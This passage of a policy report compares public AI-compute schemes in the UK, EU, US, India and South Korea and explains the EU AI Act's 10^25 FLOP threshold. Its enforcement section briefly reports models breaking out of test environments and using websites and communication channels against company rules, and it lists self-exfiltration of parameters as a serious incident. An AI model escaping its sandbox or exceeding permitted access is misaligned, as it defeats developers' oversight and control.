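| Gateway | Researchers in any UK organisation | 10,000 in 3 months | 5 chips running throughout | 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized firms | 20,000 in 3 months | 9 chips running throughout | 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP |
| AI Open Access | Projects in chosen fields of science | 1.4 million in 6 or 12 months | 320 chips for 6 months | 2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Sovereign AI | Selected start-ups | 1 million | 230 chips for 6 months | 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP |

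The largest open award would be slightly more than enough to train a model like Qwen3-8B from scratch. That award is a fifth of the European Union's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. The small routes suit people who want to test code or adapt an existing model. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* recommends the Gateway route to first-time users.

Another route, Innovator, offered larger awards and closed to applications in January 2026. UKRI used it to try out distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. According to Startup Mag, the criteria included the project's potential to advance AI research, the case for the hours requested, and ethics. Assessors sorted proposals into three tiers. The top tier had priority, and a partial lottery could decide between proposals in the middle tier until the hours ran out. Reviewers often can't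 rank middling proposals reliably, and a lottery at least stops them from favouring well-known names. Newcomers had to show in the first month that their project worked before UKRI released the rest of their hours.

Peer review screens out some weak projects, but it takes time, and a company with a product to launch may not be able to wait for a deadline. Fixed calls also limit the number of large awards. The current Open Access call has an indicative budget of 8 million GPU-hours, about two months of Isambard-AI's full capacity, which is enough for fewer than six projects at the maximum award.

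Results so far are mostly counts, such as the number of projects supported. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026) reports that Dawn has supported over 350 projects, including work on personalised cancer vaccines. In November 2026 the government published a first evaluation by the consultancy London Economics. It covers the programme's set-up and early operation, which is too early a stage to judge the value of the research.

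British plans have also changed with the government. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024) cites a cancelled exascale supercomputer, which would have been capable of 10^18 operations per second and cost around £900 million. The 2025 roadmap then promised a new machine in Edinburgh. Salmon describes long arguments between Labour and its predecessors over whether anyone had allocated the money.

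### Shared machines in Europe and America

The European Union allocates computing power across borders through EuroHPC, the body behind Europe's shared supercomputers. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) puts EuroHPC's budget at about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. Researchers use the machines free of charge. Companies can take part if they commit to publishing their results, which is likely to deter firms that sell their results. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that EuroHPC reserves half the computing time for researchers based in the EU and lets member states allocate the rest.

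The EU launched its AI Factories in late 2024, partly in response to that problem. They combine supercomputers with support for start-ups and industry. As of August 2025, the EU planned 15 factories by 2026 and nine new supercomputers, which would triple EuroHPC's AI capacity. The largest European machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

In 2025 the European Commission proposed gigafactories, which would be several times larger than the EU's AI factories, with around 100,000 advanced chips each. It also proposed a €20 billion fund to attract private investors. Those investors will expect a return, so much of the capacity will presumably go to paying customers, and a gigafactory may resemble a subsidised commercial data centre more than a research facility.

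The American scheme, the National AI Research Resource, owns very little computing power itself. It began as a pilot in which federal agencies offered time on their supercomputers and 26 companies and non-profits contributed resources, such as cloud credits from Microsoft and Nvidia. Nagar and Eaves estimate its total computing power at 3.77 × 10^18 operations per second, which they equate to about 5,000 H100s, though at 10^15 operations per second for each chip it would be nearer 3,800. In 2025 the National Science Foundation, which leads the pilot, began looking for an organisation to run a permanent version. That November President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, under which the Department of Energy is to connect its supercomputers and scientific data for AI research.

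Donations let the United States start quickly and cheaply, but part of the supply now depends on the donors' goodwill. A student who learns on free Microsoft credits may well go on to rent from Microsoft. Some states have added their own programmes. New York has a university consortium called Empire AI, while California had only a plan to study its proposed CalCompute when Nagar and Eaves wrote.

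### India's subsidised market

India mostly relies on rented computing power. Under the IndiaAI Mission, private companies bid to supply each type of chip, the lowest bid sets the price, and the government pays part of the user's bill. Suppliers buy the chips and pay for the data centre. They include large Indian groups such as Jio Platforms and Tata Communications as well as smaller cloud firms. When officials call chips "onboarded", they mean a supplier has agreed to offer them on these terms.

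Suppose a start-up wants 1,000 H100s for 30 days, or 720,000 GPU-hours. A January 2025 price list from PIB, the Indian government's press office, gives a market price of ₹450 per GPU-hour for a one-month reservation and a lowest bid of ₹149. The usual subsidy is 40% of the bid.

| | Per GPU-hour | 1,000 GPUs for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Listed market price | ₹450 | ₹324 million |
| Lowest bid | ₹149 | ₹107.3 million |
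| The state pays 40% | ₹59.60 | ₹42.9 million |
| The start-up pays 60% | ₹89.40 | ₹64.4 million |

At the exchange rate at the time, the start-up pays about $750,000 and the state $500,000 for computing with a list price of nearly $3.8 million. The start-up's 60% share of the total paid fits the official user price. Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025) reports ₹92 an hour for an H100, which is 60% of the ₹153 on-demand bid in the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). The widely advertised ₹65 is an average across all chip types, including much weaker ones, and nobody gets an H100 at that price.

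Most of the apparent saving comes from the bidding. On these figures, each rupee of subsidy saves the start-up six, but the market prices used in that comparison may be unreliable. The same price list puts a single H100 at ₹480 an hour on demand and a machine with eight of them at ₹11,208, nearly three times as much per chip, while the winning bidder charged the same per chip for both. At least one of those market prices is a poor guide to what customers pay. If the real market rate is closer to the bids, the scheme saves users little more than the state spends.

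Some evidence still suggests that the bids were low. An official quoted in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) said that the suppliers would have to charge foreign customers more than these prices.

### Chips without users

Low prices have not been enough to get most of the chips used. In March 2026, telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) reported that users were running only a fifth of the chips on the portal. It attributes this to slow deployment, a slow allocation process and users' lack of money. The personal site veda.ng relays an Economic Times report on a letter from IndiaAI to its suppliers. By that account, suppliers had committed 33,099 chips, IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of them to users, and users were running 7,418.

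About 62% of the chips had no user, and another 16% were assigned to someone who wasn't using them. Faster paperwork might help with both, but the larger share seems to reflect that too few people applied or too few were approved. In October an official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake". Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026) also quotes an estimate that nearly 80% of the chips are idle, but this may well come from the same letter.

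Rhodium Group, a research firm whose analysis Financial Express summarises, thinks the problem lies in Indian demand. If it is right, cheaper chips alone will change little. Large Indian IT companies prefer global clouds and mostly deploy other people's models, and few start-ups train their own. Most AI products that Indians use are foreign and run on foreign clouds. Indian AI start-ups raised only $1.3 billion in the previous year.

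Users have more practical complaints. In *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), consultant Abhijeet Kate says that a seven-day limit on leases makes it risky to fine-tune a model, since the run may outlast the lease. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, wants reliability guarantees and points to past breakdowns at AIRAWAT, an older public supercomputer. He also says that many of the available chips are better suited to inference than to training a frontier model. A pool can therefore have thousands of idle chips and still lack the 500 suitable ones that a team needs for a month.

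In response, the government will probably encourage suppliers to sell spare capacity abroad at commercial rates, which would keep them in business until Indian demand grows. In the next bidding round, for 10,000 new chips, it also plans to buy five years of GPU time up front and then allocate it to applicants. Those 438 million GPU-hours would cost about ₹50 billion at the average bid of ₹115 an hour in the first three rounds, which is more than the ₹45.6 billion set aside for computing in the mission's entire five-year budget. Users' payments would recover some of that, but only for the hours they used. Under the new terms, taxpayers will bear the cost of idle chips, which suppliers have borne until now.

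This change strengthens an objection that Nishant Sahdev raised in August in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026). He argues that computing gets cheaper every year without public help, while good data in Indian languages does not appear unless someone pays for it. He describes the chips India is buying as a perishable good. That description was a little unfair when he wrote it, because the mission mainly rented chips and left suppliers to absorb the fall in their value. A five-year purchase at a fixed price exposes the state to that loss. Bids for a one-month H100 reservation fell from ₹149 to ₹134 between January and May 2025.

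Defenders can answer that a researcher who needs chips this year gains nothing from lower prices in 2030. Turning datasets into models also takes computing power. Subbarao welcomes the subsidised prices but still agrees with Sahdev about the balance, and told Singh that 50,000 H100s would not make up for a developer's shortage of text in Indian languages.

### Who received the hours in India

India's government had approved 237 projects and 9.318 million GPU-hours by August 2026, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That averages about 39,000 GPU-hours per project, equivalent to running 55 chips for a month. If all used at once, the program's 45,000 chips could supply all the approved hours in about nine days.

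Lokmat Times reports that in an earlier breakdown of 190 projects, 78 belonged to government bodies, 76 to start-ups and small firms, 27 to academics and researchers, and the rest to students and early-stage researchers. Government bodies had the most projects in a scheme that officials usually present as help for start-ups and universities. The breakdown doesn't show how many hours of computing each group received.

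Actual spending is far below the announced budget. India's cabinet approved ₹103.7 billion (a little over $1 billion) over five years in March 2024. IndiaAI had received ₹4 billion of that by February 2026, according to a parliamentary answer cited by veda.ng. The government also cut its allocation for 2025–26 from ₹20 billion to ₹8 billion, according to budget documents described by Financial Express. Part of the underspending reflects idle chips, because the subsidy depends on use.

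The mission has produced models. ANI lists two from the start-up Sarvam AI, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, along with speech, multilingual and video models from other developers. Another start-up, Soket AI, was to build a model with 120 billion parameters when the ministry selected it in 2025. What it released in late 2026, EKA-1, has 26 billion parameters and was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens. If all the parameters are active for each token, the 6ND formula gives

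6 × (2.6 × 10^10) × (7.5 × 10^12) ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

which is about an eighth of the European threshold. A smaller model may have been the sensible choice, since it is cheaper to run and can work on a customer's own computers. The government's lists of launches say nothing about how good the models are or how many people use them.

### Capacity for chosen firms

Spreading computing hours over hundreds of projects produces few large models. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY told Singh that India should concentrate its subsidised chips on a few deserving developers, because the benefits of scale grow disproportionately at the frontier. Subbarao would instead start with small allocations that researchers can get without much paperwork, and give larger ones to start-ups that show results. He worries that first-come-first-served access favours institutions that already know how to write proposals.

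India has in practice done both. Alongside the 237 projects, it has selected 20 proposals for foundation models, the large general models on which other products are built. Sarvam's deal is by far the best documented. It provided 4,096 H100s for six months, at a reported cost of ₹2.47 billion. The resulting 18 million or so GPU-hours are almost twice the total for the 237 projects, so the official total evidently leaves them out. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 2.5 × 10^25 operations in six months. A public allocation can therefore take a developer past the European threshold if the developer uses most of it on one model.

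Reports differ on how much of its computing bill Sarvam paid. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* quotes a person familiar with the scheme as saying the state covers the whole cost of computing for foundation models. veda.ng relays figures showing that Sarvam's subsidy was ₹987 million, exactly 40% of the bill. Either way, Sarvam received most of the early subsidies, since Outlook Business puts the total paid out by then at about ₹1.12 billion.

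That is close to 90% for one company. Critics of industrial policy have long argued that officials are bad at choosing companies. Officials may back the best-connected applicant, whose competitors then have to compete against cheap chips. Defenders usually reply that the choice is unavoidable, because ten teams with 400 chips each would all have fallen well short of a competitive large model, and private investors in India were not going to fund one. Neither side has much evidence yet, because nobody knows what Sarvam would have built without the subsidy.

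A stake in Sarvam, an Indian AI startup, would compensate taxpayers for the risk of subsidising it. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the subsidy takes the form of instruments that the state can convert into 1 to 2% of the company. A funding round was valuing Sarvam at $1.5 billion, so 1% would be worth $15 million on paper, against a subsidy of roughly $11 million. The Ada Lovelace Institute found in 2024 that governments rarely asked for equity or a share of profits. They more often required recipients to publish openly or use a particular licence, whereas India lets its model developers keep their intellectual property.

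The UK has made a similar choice with its Sovereign AI unit, a £500 million fund that operates like a venture capital firm. Each start-up can receive up to 1 million GPU-hours, and six companies were the first to get access, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. If all six took the maximum, they would use 6 million hours, three quarters of the total that the Open Access call offers to scientists across the country. An earlier pilot call for researchers asked applicants for evidence that they were held back by a lack of computing power, not a lack of expertise. This test is useful because it excludes people who would leave their chips idle.

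In 2025, South Korea budgeted about 1.46 trillion won, roughly $1 billion, to buy some 13,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which the cloud companies Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao install and run. The government distributes the capacity to universities and companies. It also supports a contest to build national AI models, which began with five teams and eliminates some of them as it goes on. Officials still choose which teams to support, but they can correct a bad choice within months. However, the contest gives teams reason to train their models for the next evaluation instead of for customers.

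### Compared with private clusters

The simplest objection to all five schemes is that they are too small to matter. The next table shows how long different clusters would take to reach 10^25 FLOP if one user had every chip and each chip were an H100 running at 40% utilisation.

| Cluster | Chips | Days to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam's allocation, India | 4,096 | 71 |
| US pilot (equivalent) | 5,000 | 58 |
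| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 | 53 |
| Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 16,384 | 18 |
| JUPITER, EU | 24,000 | 12 |
| Planned EU gigafactory | 100,000 | 3 |
| xAI's Colossus, 2025 | 200,000 | 1.4 |

Even this comparison overstates the computing power available to any one user of the public machines. Hundreds of projects share Isambard-AI, and the American pilot's capacity is spread over many sites. The gap in spending is even wider. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to invest $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026 alone, more than 150 times India's five-year budget for the whole mission. A government cannot match the leading companies with a scheme of this size.

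People whom the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed said that researchers and start-ups mainly need small clusters for development, along with software and technical help, and that even modest access can transform a small company. Kate told Singh that more than 60% of the Indian start-ups asking for access want to run models, not train them. Allocations for this kind of work are best compared with what a university could afford on its own.

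Nagar and Eaves worry instead that the American pilot is too small for the number of people who might use it. Its 5,000 chips could provide about 44 million GPU-hours a year. That would serve about 4,400 projects at 10,000 hours each, the limit of the UK's Gateway route, but the United States has thousands of universities and colleges. A few dozen larger awards would use all the available hours. Nagar and Eaves's case for expansion is convincing for the United States, but India's experience suggests that a government should check who is waiting for computing power before it orders more chips.

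### Where the money ends up

Public money for computing power goes mostly to companies that already dominate the market. India set up its mission partly to reduce its dependence on such companies, but two Nvidia models, the H100 and the H200, accounted for 14,376 of the 18,693 chips (77%) in the first round of its scheme, and suppliers offered other Nvidia chips as well. India's price list also includes Amazon's own chips, and ZenteiQ, one of the Indian developers, trained its models on Google's. Isambard-AI, JUPITER and the machines South Korea is buying all use Nvidia chips. Davies and Vipra warn that public compute may entrench monopolies, and that vouchers in particular may simply subsidise incumbents.

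Governments reply that they have to buy the chips that are available. Jitin Prasada, India's junior IT minister, told parliament that the scheme uses chips from global suppliers because current supply chains offer few alternatives. A large buyer can still choose among those suppliers. The UK's £36 million expansion at Cambridge uses chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival, and the department says that variety makes the national system more resilient. Researchers then have to adapt software written for Nvidia chips.

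Davies and Vipra suggest attaching conditions to access, treating procurement as part of a wider industrial strategy, and keeping industry lobbyists away from the decisions. Keeping lobbyists away will be hard in India, where the suppliers asked for permission to sell their spare capacity abroad and the government agreed.

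## How does the European Union's training-compute threshold work?

The European Union's AI Act applies to the developer of a model no matter who paid for the chips, so a start-up that trained a model on free EuroHPC hours would have the same duties as a company that used its own data centre. The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into their products. Anyone who puts such a model on the European market has to document it and have a copyright policy, though the duties are lighter for open-source models. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, also have to look for serious dangers and reduce them. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute helps identify these models.

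### Capability first, compute second

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Commission can assess with benchmarks and other technical tools. Elsewhere, the AI Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that this level rises as the best models improve.

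Benchmarks give results only once a model exists, and experts can disagree about what the results mean, so the article adds a compute threshold. If the cumulative computation used to train a model is greater than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, and the provider has to show otherwise. The Act uses "provider" to mean the company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

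The threshold can become a less accurate proxy for the capability test, because it stays the same while the best models improve. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, was close to the frontier in 2024. A new model trained with the same amount of compute would probably be well behind the frontier today, but it would still be presumed to meet the test.

The Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, a law firm's copy of the annex, begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and training compute. An older Commission question-and-answer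 page also mentions capability evaluations, the number of users and access to tools. A small model that learned much of its skill from a larger one is an obvious candidate for designation, since its own training may have used little compute.

The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, which amends details of a law without a full legislative procedure. It can do so only when necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, calls 10^25 an "initial threshold" and provides for adjustments as algorithms and hardware improve. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block a delegated act within three months, or six if the act needs longer scrutiny. The July 2026 text still has the original figure, although some researchers think it should be higher.

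That text takes account of the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending regulation best known for postponing the rules on high-risk systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the regulation's official text, which leaves Articles 51 to 55 unchanged. Its changes to the neighbouring articles affect the code of practice and the Commission's powers over finished AI products.

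### Notification and rebuttal

The European Commission's text of *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after the model meets the requirement or the provider learns that it will. The second trigger matters more for large developers. A company training a model on 100,000 H100s passes the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about three days. If the two weeks began only then, the model's training compute could reach nearly six times the threshold before the deadline.

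Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should therefore estimate the total compute before they start the main pre-training run. An estimate above 10^25 starts the two-week notification period. A provider with a lower estimate has to keep track of its compute during and after training, because later fine-tuning could take the same model over the threshold. At the notification stage, the Commission relies on the provider's own estimate, which is given to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, with an explanation of how the provider calculated it.

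A provider can include arguments against the classification with its notification. It can use actual or forecast benchmark results to argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, and the Commission strongly advises it to add details of the architecture, data and training methods. To succeed, these arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model's total training compute exceeds the threshold. A provider whose model used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and has mediocre benchmark scores presumably has a much better chance than one whose model used 10^26.

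The provider may instead accept that the model is highly capable and argue that it still poses no systemic risk. This looks much harder, because the Commission does not accept safety measures as grounds for an exemption. A filter for dangerous requests, for example, counts only towards the provider's duty to reduce risk.

The extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, and they continue while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must then notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

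A provider that fails to notify the Commission risks a fine, and the Commission can still designate the model. When the Commission designates a model for its capabilities or impact, the duties begin on the day it informs the provider. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

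### The lower line at 10^23

The Act gives no compute figure for general-purpose models as a whole. Its preamble mentions models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. The Commission turned this into an indicative criterion in its guidelines. Under it, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission changed the figure after a public consultation because the smaller models among its original examples came from academics and research non-profits rather than companies.

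The criterion combines model size and the amount of training data, which can give odd results. In the Commission's examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with 600 million parameters exceeds it at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text.

A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP is not necessarily general-purpose. One that only transcribes speech or only plays chess does not qualify, even if training it took 10^24 FLOP. In exceptional cases, a model below 10^23 FLOP can qualify because it is unusually versatile. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

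### What goes into the total

For the 10^23 criterion, providers count only the operations that directly update the model's parameters, but for the 10^25 threshold they count all operations that contributed to its capabilities, apart from exceptions listed in an annex to the Commission's guidelines.

| Counts towards 10^25 | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to find weaknesses |
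| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training earlier models whose parameters go into the new one | Training a "parent" model that the new one learns from by distillation |
| | Failed experiments and research that only teaches the staff something |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |

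All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision.

Suppose a developer uses Llama 3.1 405B to write 10 trillion tokens of text and keeps only the best trillion. Running that model takes about 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so generating the text takes 8.1 × 10^24. The developer adds the trillion tokens to other data and trains a new model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens in all. By the 6ND formula, this takes another 6.3 × 10^24. Neither step reaches the threshold alone, but together they do:

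8.1 × 10^24 + 6.3 × 10^24 ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The sum does not include the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, because that model is only the parent. If the developer had downloaded the same trillion tokens from a public collection, the new model's total would have been 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold.

Industry has objected to counting synthetic data at all. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that generated text often never reaches the final training set, and that developers cannot isolate the compute behind the portion that does. The Commission's rule avoids the second problem by having developers count every sample they generate, so they don't need to separate out the ones they kept. But it strengthens the first objection, because a developer who carefully filters out 90% of its samples ends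 up with a higher total than one who keeps them all to get the same amount of training data.

Providers may use any method of estimation as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%, so an estimate of 9 × 10^24 is acceptable if the true total is between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25. A provider can therefore, in good faith, fail to report a model that exceeds the threshold. The allowance also makes the second significant figure in a notification rather meaningless. But an estimate made before training can hardly be exact, and providers must record their assumptions, which the Commission can check later.

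### When a modifier becomes a provider

When a provider trains its own model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model. If another company trains the model further, that company becomes the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. The guidelines' indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

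A third of Llama 3.1 405B's total training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company updating all of the model's parameters would need to train it on roughly 5.2 trillion more tokens to use that much compute, which would take 1,000 H100s a year. The largest open award of public computing time in the UK, about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, would provide less than a sixth of the compute needed.

Meta published the figures behind that total. When a modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a third of the legal threshold instead. This is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The table applies both tests to the same Llama model.

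| Extra training | Compute | Share of the original | New provider if the original total is known? | New provider if it is unknown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10^22 | 0.06% | No | No |
| 2 trillion tokens | 4.9 × 10^24 | 13% | No | Yes |
| 6 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^25 | 38% | Yes | Yes |

In the middle row, the modifier's legal position depends on what the original developer disclosed. If the developer of a model above 10^25 FLOP keeps its training compute secret, a lower threshold always applies to everyone who modifies the model, so a company that wants others to build on its model has a reason to publish the figure.

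A company that exceeds the threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on all the duties for such models and has to notify the Commission. With other models, it only has to document its own changes and the data it used for them. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the test. The test can also miss dangerous changes that take little compute. Fine-tuning on ten billion tokens is more than enough to weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, but it uses about a five-hundredth of the compute needed to make the modifier a provider. Since the criterion is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that such a change was significant, but the company would have had little warning.

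### What the systemic-risk category adds

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists four duties on top of those for every general-purpose model.

| Duty | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | Test the model with standardised protocols and up-to-date tools, and document adversarial testing, which means trying to provoke dangerous behaviour |
| Risk mitigation | Assess and reduce systemic risks that come from developing, releasing or using the model |
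| Incident reporting | Track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities without undue delay |
| Cybersecurity | Protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse |

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises model providers. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the harms that the Commission says these providers must address: disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, models that escape human control, cyberattacks, manipulation of people and damage to fundamental rights. Serious incidents include major security breaches, and the guidelines mention a model that copies its own parameters out of the company's systems.

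A provider that has notified the Commission can continue training without waiting for approval, so these requirements do not amount to a licence. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the paperwork unless their model falls into the systemic-risk category.

It is less clear how far the duties apply to models that haven't been released. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main pre-training run, and providers must assess risks from then on. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that plans to sell its model in Europe probably can't rely on that exclusion, since it has to notify the Commission before training ends. A company that only uses its model internally has a stronger case, unless that use is essential to a product it sells or affects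 people's rights in the EU. The guidelines treat such internal uses as placing the model on the market.

### The code of practice

The Act states the four duties in general terms and doesn't specify how many tests are enough or how secure a data centre must be. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. A provider that signs and follows the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission then focuses on checking whether the provider keeps to it. The Commission may also reduce a fine for a provider that has carried out its commitments.

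A company that refuses to sign the code must still meet all its duties under the Act and show by other means that it does, for example by comparing its own measures with those in the code and explaining the gaps. The Commission warns that such companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A company can reject a single chapter, but it then can't use the code to show that it meets the duties covered by that chapter.

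The code offers less legal protection than harmonised standards would, because only those standards would create a legal presumption that a provider complies. European standards bodies have yet to complete them. Until they do, signatories can use the code as a recognised way to argue that they comply, but the Commission can still find that they fell short.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the code of practice. Meta is the best-known exception (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). When the guidelines came out, the Commission could have made a code binding on everyone through an implementing act. The Digital Omnibus replaced the paragraph that contained this power. Under the new version, in the Future of Life Institute's copy,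 the Commission only assesses codes and publishes its view of whether they are adequate. It can therefore no longer use that route to impose the code on a company that refuses to sign.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have owed these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not penalize violations for the first year. Providers of models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. During the first year, the AI Office held what the Commission calls compliance dialogues with companies. CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Office expects to continue these talks and to use its formal powers where the talks prove insufficient.

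Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to €15 million, or up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million. A further regulation, in force since 10 August, covers how providers must give evaluators access to a model and the procedure for cases that may end in a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

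The AI Office also took on 38 more people, according to the Associated Press story *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, carried by KIRO 7. That is a small team to oversee companies with thousands of staff, so the office will depend partly on tips. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure tool for whistleblowers and a channel for complaints from firms that build products on another company's model.

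The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. These powers include entering business premises in the EU, sealing records, questioning staff and imposing daily penalties. The Office therefore has more ways to investigate such a chatbot than the model it runs on.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. An article on the legal site Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while the lawyer Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. The first of two sets covered security, independent evaluations and how providers monitor their models after release. Only this set concerns duties that depend on the 10^25 threshold. The second set, which included questions about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had neither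 published a summary of their training data nor joined the informal talks. The copyright questions apply to any general-purpose model, so many more companies had to answer them.

The Commission has not named the recipients, but Mondaq reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed they include developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The documents were titled "Simple request for information", which may have misled some recipients, because the new rules for AI systems do not require a company to answer a simple request, while a model provider that ignores one can face the full fine.

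In mid-September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying the German technology site Heise, reported formal requests to several companies after models had broken out of their test environments. These may be the same requests as in August. The incidents included OpenAI models using websites and communication channels against the company's internal rules. A Commission spokesperson said it was high time that providers got their most advanced models under control. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so it can examine such models without relying only on what companies tell it.

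The matter was still open in the autumn. Euronews covered it in October under the headline *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and on 24 November *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Neither report announces a fine or an order to withdraw a model. Both companies' leading models are presumably far above 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold is unlikely to be in dispute. The harder questions for the Commission are whether the companies reported the incidents promptly and took good enough precautions, and a count of training operations doesn't help answer either question.

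## How do American and South Korean laws use thresholds?

The American threshold is slightly older than the European one. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Companies had to report on the training, how they protected it from theft, who held the finished model's parameters, and the results of tests that tried to provoke dangerous behaviour. The reporting rule did not require them to fix problems found in those tests. The order also covered owners of very large computing clusters.

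For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, out of concern that a fairly small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s reach 10^23 operations in about three days, so a university lab with a decent public allocation could have been required to report to the federal government. The state laws that followed have no lower threshold for biology. They cover only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so a model that handles only protein sequences probably falls outside them, however much compute its training used.

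Both figures were provisional, and the Commerce Department was supposed to replace and update them. It had proposed quarterly reports but had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### California's first attempt

By then California had tried to go further. In August 2024 both houses passed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A fine-tuned version of such a model was also covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut the model down completely and to get a yearly outside audit, and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

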